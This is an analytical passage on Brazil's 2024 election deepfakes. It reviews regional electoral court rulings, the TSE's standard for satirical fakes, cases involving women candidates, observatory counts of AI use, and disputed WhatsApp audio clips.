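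Damasceno and colleagues are broadly favorable to the PPED and call the center an institutional advance. They credit SIADE with deepfake-detection tools that the court's published procedures do not describe. They object that the court released only aggregate figures, without average response times or the share of cases resolved, so outsiders can't judge whether the program worked. They also think it depends too heavily on private platforms, citing the suspension of X as an example. They recommend public dashboards, data that can be compared across elections, and independent audits.

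The criticism of the data is fair, and the court's own account of SIADE strengthens it. According to the results report, the new version of the system could list every action by every user, in addition to the platforms' entries and the AEED's checks on them. Some of those records may be incomplete, particularly for X, but the court evidently had much of the information that Damasceno and colleagues want.

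Readers could conclude little from a removal rate alone, because staff could raise it by forwarding only the most blatant cases, and a platform could raise it by deleting lawful posts to satisfy the court. It would be more useful to publish each of the 390 referrals with its category, the platform's decision and the time taken. A researcher could read them all in a few days.

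## Deepfakes in the 2024 campaign

Evidence on deepfakes comes from court rulings and outside researchers because the center published no count. A fake about a mayoral candidate usually mattered in only one municipality, so complaints went to the local electoral judge and then, on appeal, to the regional electoral court. The TSE wrote the deepfake ban, but regional courts and local judges applied it and interpreted it differently, according to the AI Observatory in Elections' *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024).

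Some TREs also had their own programs. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that Ceará's TRE launched a program in April 2024, apparently linked to the alert system, to detect and remove disinformation. Goiás's TRE and a local university built an app that uses AI to search social media for false claims about the state's elections. A candidate could also go straight to a judge, the police or the platform, and the center might never hear of the case.

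### The 101 rulings

For her master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, *Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições*, Azevedo (2025) searched the case law of every regional electoral court (TRE) for "deepfake" and "deep fake". She found 137 rulings, discarded 36 as unrelated, and analyzed the other 101, which came from 21 of the 27 TREs and all concerned the 2024 elections. São Paulo's court had the most.

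The sample consists of decisions by panels of judges, mostly on appeal. It excludes cases that ended with a local judge's order and fakes that platforms removed before anyone sued.

Men were the alleged targets in 61 cases and women in 11. Four cases allegedly targeted both, 23 had no direct target, and two files were sealed or missing. Some of the cases without a direct target involved candidates who had faked an endorsement of themselves. The accused were men in 70 cases, women in 11 and anonymous profiles in six.

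Women made up 34% of candidates in 2024 but 15% of the targets in cases that involved only men or only women. Azevedo suggests that men were more exposed because more of them ran. This explains only part of the gap, and the office at stake may explain the rest. If most of the cases concerned mayoral races, as seems likely, the targets should be compared with candidates for mayor. Women won 13% of those races, so they may not have been underrepresented among the targets.

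The courts found a deepfake in 41 of the 101 cases and did not find one in the other 60 (59%). The dissertation gives 54.9% in one passage, which doesn't match its count. The 60 recordings were not necessarily genuine, because the judges never addressed whether the recording was a deepfake in eight cases, found too little evidence in seven, and rejected a few on procedural grounds, such as a late appeal.

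### What counted as a deepfake

Digital manipulation was the main reason given in 19 of the 41 rulings that found a deepfake. But many panels added their own tests of whether the fake was convincing, whether it could do harm and how many people had seen it. Azevedo objects that the 2024 ban contains none of these tests.

Regional electoral courts (TREs) often made exceptions for humor. Those in Ceará, Goiás and Pernambuco rejected complaints about content they considered satirical. Maranhão's court went further in January 2025 and held that free expression protected a deepfake mocking local politicians, because it contained no knowingly false claim and no call to vote against anyone.

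Local judges reasoned similarly. The AI Observatory in Elections reviewed 60 decisions from 16 August to 7 October that contained the term "artificial intelligence". A judge in Tauá, Ceará, found a video featuring a flying saucer plainly playful. Another, in São Paulo, refused to remove a crude image of a mayoral candidate in a jail cell. Some judges were stricter about labels. One in Teresina suspended an election broadcast because it did not disclose that its music was AI-generated.

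Other complaints failed for lack of proof. Pará's TRE held that it could not treat a recording as manipulated without technical evidence, unless the manipulation was crude enough to see. Courts in Bahia and Minas Gerais also wanted expert analysis in some cases, although the rule doesn't require it. The Bahia case concerned a video of President Lula endorsing a candidate. The Minas Gerais case concerned a clip from an animated film with references to a candidate added, an edit that seems obvious without expert analysis.

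If courts combined these two approaches, the ban would rarely apply. They would treat crude fakes as harmless because voters see through them, and reject complaints about convincing ones for lack of proof. No court is known to have applied both that strictly, but a victim could face either one, depending on the state.

The TSE eventually rejected the argument about crude fakes. Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, had posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. An electoral judge fined him 15,000 reais. Ceará's TRE lifted the fine because it did not believe the video could help or harm a candidacy. Leitão's rival André Fernandes took the case to the TSE, where a single justice restored the fine.

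Leitão appealed to the full Superior Electoral Court, arguing that the video was crudely edited and obviously a joke. The justices unanimously rejected his appeal on 8 May 2026, 19 months after the first round of voting, in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). They held that altering a person's image or voice for electoral purposes breaks the rule, whether or not it could mislead voters. The ruling does not mention the center.

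After the Taylor Swift case in Fortaleza, the ban clearly covers jokes, since few people there can have believed she had a view on who should be mayor. It presumably also covers a video in which Salvador's mayor, Bruno Reis, put his own face on the body of a man dancing to his campaign jingle. The AI Observatory in Elections cited that video as a challenge to the idea that deepfakes are always harmful. The TSE's test is easier to apply consistently, but it doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether a recording is fake.

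A confirmed deepfake did not always lead to a penalty. In Belo Campo, Bahia, somebody posted a fake report from the national news program Jornal Nacional in which the presenter Renata Vasconcellos backed a candidate. In a ruling published on 9 December 2024, the TRE agreed that the video was a deepfake but found no abuse of the media. It considered a single humorous post too minor to count as abuse, even on an account said to have 30,000 followers.

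Regional electoral courts in Paraíba and Mato Grosso penalized similar fake endorsements by well-known broadcasters. In the Paraíba case, a judge in Pocinhos had fined a candidate for posting an AI-altered video without a label. The regional court upheld the fine in *Recurso Eleitoral 0600301-76.2024.6.15.0050*, published on 29 September 2025. These outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because the Bahia lawsuit alleged abuse, which requires proof of serious harm, while the Pocinhos case was about a fine for irregular propaganda. No source connects the center with either case.

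### Fakes of women candidates

Courts found a deepfake in seven of the 11 cases in which only women were targets, compared with 34 of the other 90. The numbers are too small to show that judges took these complaints more seriously.

The seven cases involved attacks on the candidates' honesty or competence. Two concerned the same video, in which a candidate seemed to scorn voters and admit receiving money from city hall. Another video accused a candidate of trying to buy votes with manure. None involved sexual content.

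Yet the AI Observatory in Elections found at least five cases of sexual deepfakes in the first round, all in the Southeast. In early September, Tabata Amaral, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, took legal action after somebody put her face on images of an adult actress. Weeks later, more fakes appeared of her and of Marina Helena, another candidate in the race. Candidates in Rio de Janeiro, Taubaté and Bauru went to the police over images on social media and adult websites.

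Azevedo found press coverage of several of these cases but no matching rulings, even though Amaral had reportedly asked the electoral courts to investigate. Victims may have treated the images as a matter for the police, and may also have had a quicker way to get them removed. According to the dissertation, Brazil's internet law makes platforms liable if they leave up private sexual images after the victim complains, while liability for other content usually requires a court order. If a local judge did act, the case would appear in the sample only if it reached a TRE.

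A study of rulings can therefore miss an entire kind of deepfake, and the missing rulings don't show that the electoral courts ignored these women. There is no evidence that the center handled any of these cases.

Azevedo argues that both the sexual and the nonsexual fakes were political violence against women, meaning attacks intended to drive them out of politics. This is convincing for the sexual images, but less so for the video about manure, which someone could just as easily have made about a man.

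### How common deepfakes were

The observatory is a joint project of the research group Aláfia Lab, its news site desinformante and the digital-rights organization Data Privacy Brasil. Its researchers searched platforms, news coverage and fact-checks from 16 August to 31 October 2024. They concluded that the expected mass use of AI had not happened. They found isolated cases, most of which attracted little attention, but did not report how many.

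Much of the AI use identified in 2024 was for making cheap campaign material. City council candidates with little money used AI to write jingles and, near the end of the campaign, to narrate videos. A few candidates offered chatbots that answered voters' questions.

Members of the public made many of the deceptive fakes. One video showed Amaral hugging Marçal during a televised debate and claimed that he had apologized for insulting her. On TikTok, people circulated deepfakes of the news presenter William Bonner praising council candidates.

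A team of election observers came to a similar conclusion. *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (Santano, 2025) describes how they followed 975 TikTok accounts from 4 September to 28 October, searched the platform for keywords and received leads from the observatory. They found only 20 videos they suspected of using AI. Most were humorous, and none had a broad impact.

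The observers chose TikTok partly because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, that August. But very few of the center's alerts concerned TikTok. Santano also notes that there was no automated way to collect AI content, so people had to find it manually. Both projects give decent evidence that no deepfake dominated the campaign nationally, but much weaker evidence about small towns, where a clip could matter without any researcher in São Paulo or Salvador noticing it.

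The fake with the greatest impact in the first round was a manipulated image that relied little on AI, according to the AI Observatory in Elections. Its report doesn't identify the image, but it was probably the forged medical report about Guilherme Boulos that Marçal posted to his large audience. The deepfake ban covers only audio and video, so a forged document would fall under the broader ban on fabricated content that spreads plainly false claims. The electoral courts ordered the post removed, but it is unclear whether anyone reported it to the center.

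### Why the counts cannot be combined

The alerts, rulings and observatory cases count different things, so dividing the 41 confirmed deepfakes by the center's 5,250 alerts (0.8%) does not give a meaningful rate. An alert is an allegation about any kind of disinformation, and several alerts can concern one post. Rulings are counted by lawsuit, and two lawsuits can concern the same video. The observatory's cases are uses of AI that its researchers happened to find, including legal jingles.

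The figures also cannot be added together, because the collections overlap. Fake endorsements by Bonner appear in both the rulings and the observatory's report, and the TikTok observers worked with the observatory. Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024), in *Construindo Consensos*, also searched for TRE rulings on deepfakes until 19 September 2024, using almost the same keywords as Azevedo, so the two studies presumably include some of the same rulings.

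Researchers cannot calculate the center's detection rate because no figures exist for how many deepfakes circulated or how many of them the center identified.

### Audio on messaging apps

André Fernandes, who had taken the celebrity video to the TSE, was also at the center of the campaign's most difficult deepfake dispute. During the October 2024 runoff, an audio clip spread through WhatsApp groups in Fortaleza. In it, a voice like his said he was afraid his opponent had overtaken him and talked of giving large sums of money to pastors and community leaders. Fernandes said AI had generated the clip and that he had complained to the Federal Police.

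Comprova, a fact-checking project, asked experts to examine the recording. One found irregular rhythm and intonation, among other signs that the voice might have been generated, edited or imitated. Another concluded that the voice was Fernandes's own. Automated detection sites also disagreed. The case was still in court when the AI Observatory in Elections published its report, which mentions no role for the center.

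The clip may have been a fake made to attack Fernandes or a real recording that he had good reason to disown. Voters had to decide which within days. The center's procedure offered little help with clips in private groups. Even with a copy of the file, its staff would have faced the same disagreement among experts.

A court may decline to fine someone for sharing a deepfake even when it agrees that the video is fake. In Paraná, somebody sent a WhatsApp group a deepfake video in which a candidate seemed to admit that she feared a rival. A judge imposed a fine of 10,000 reais. In a ruling published on 24 April 2025, the regional electoral court (TRE) agreed that the video was a deepfake but canceled the fine, because the group was private and there was no evidence that the video had gone viral. It upheld a separate penalty of 2,824 reais against the defendant for distorting the facts and withholding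 information about the group's administrators.

The court noted that the group had 67 members, or 2.79% of the municipality's voters. That implies an electorate of about 2,400, so 67 people could decide a close race. Regional electoral courts (TREs) in Sergipe and Pará also treated private WhatsApp groups as largely outside the propaganda rules.

This approach is reasonable, since few people would want electoral judges policing their family chats. But it makes it hard for victims to show that a clip has gone viral. A candidate has to find copies in other private groups, and the people best able to provide them may be the ones who shared the clip.
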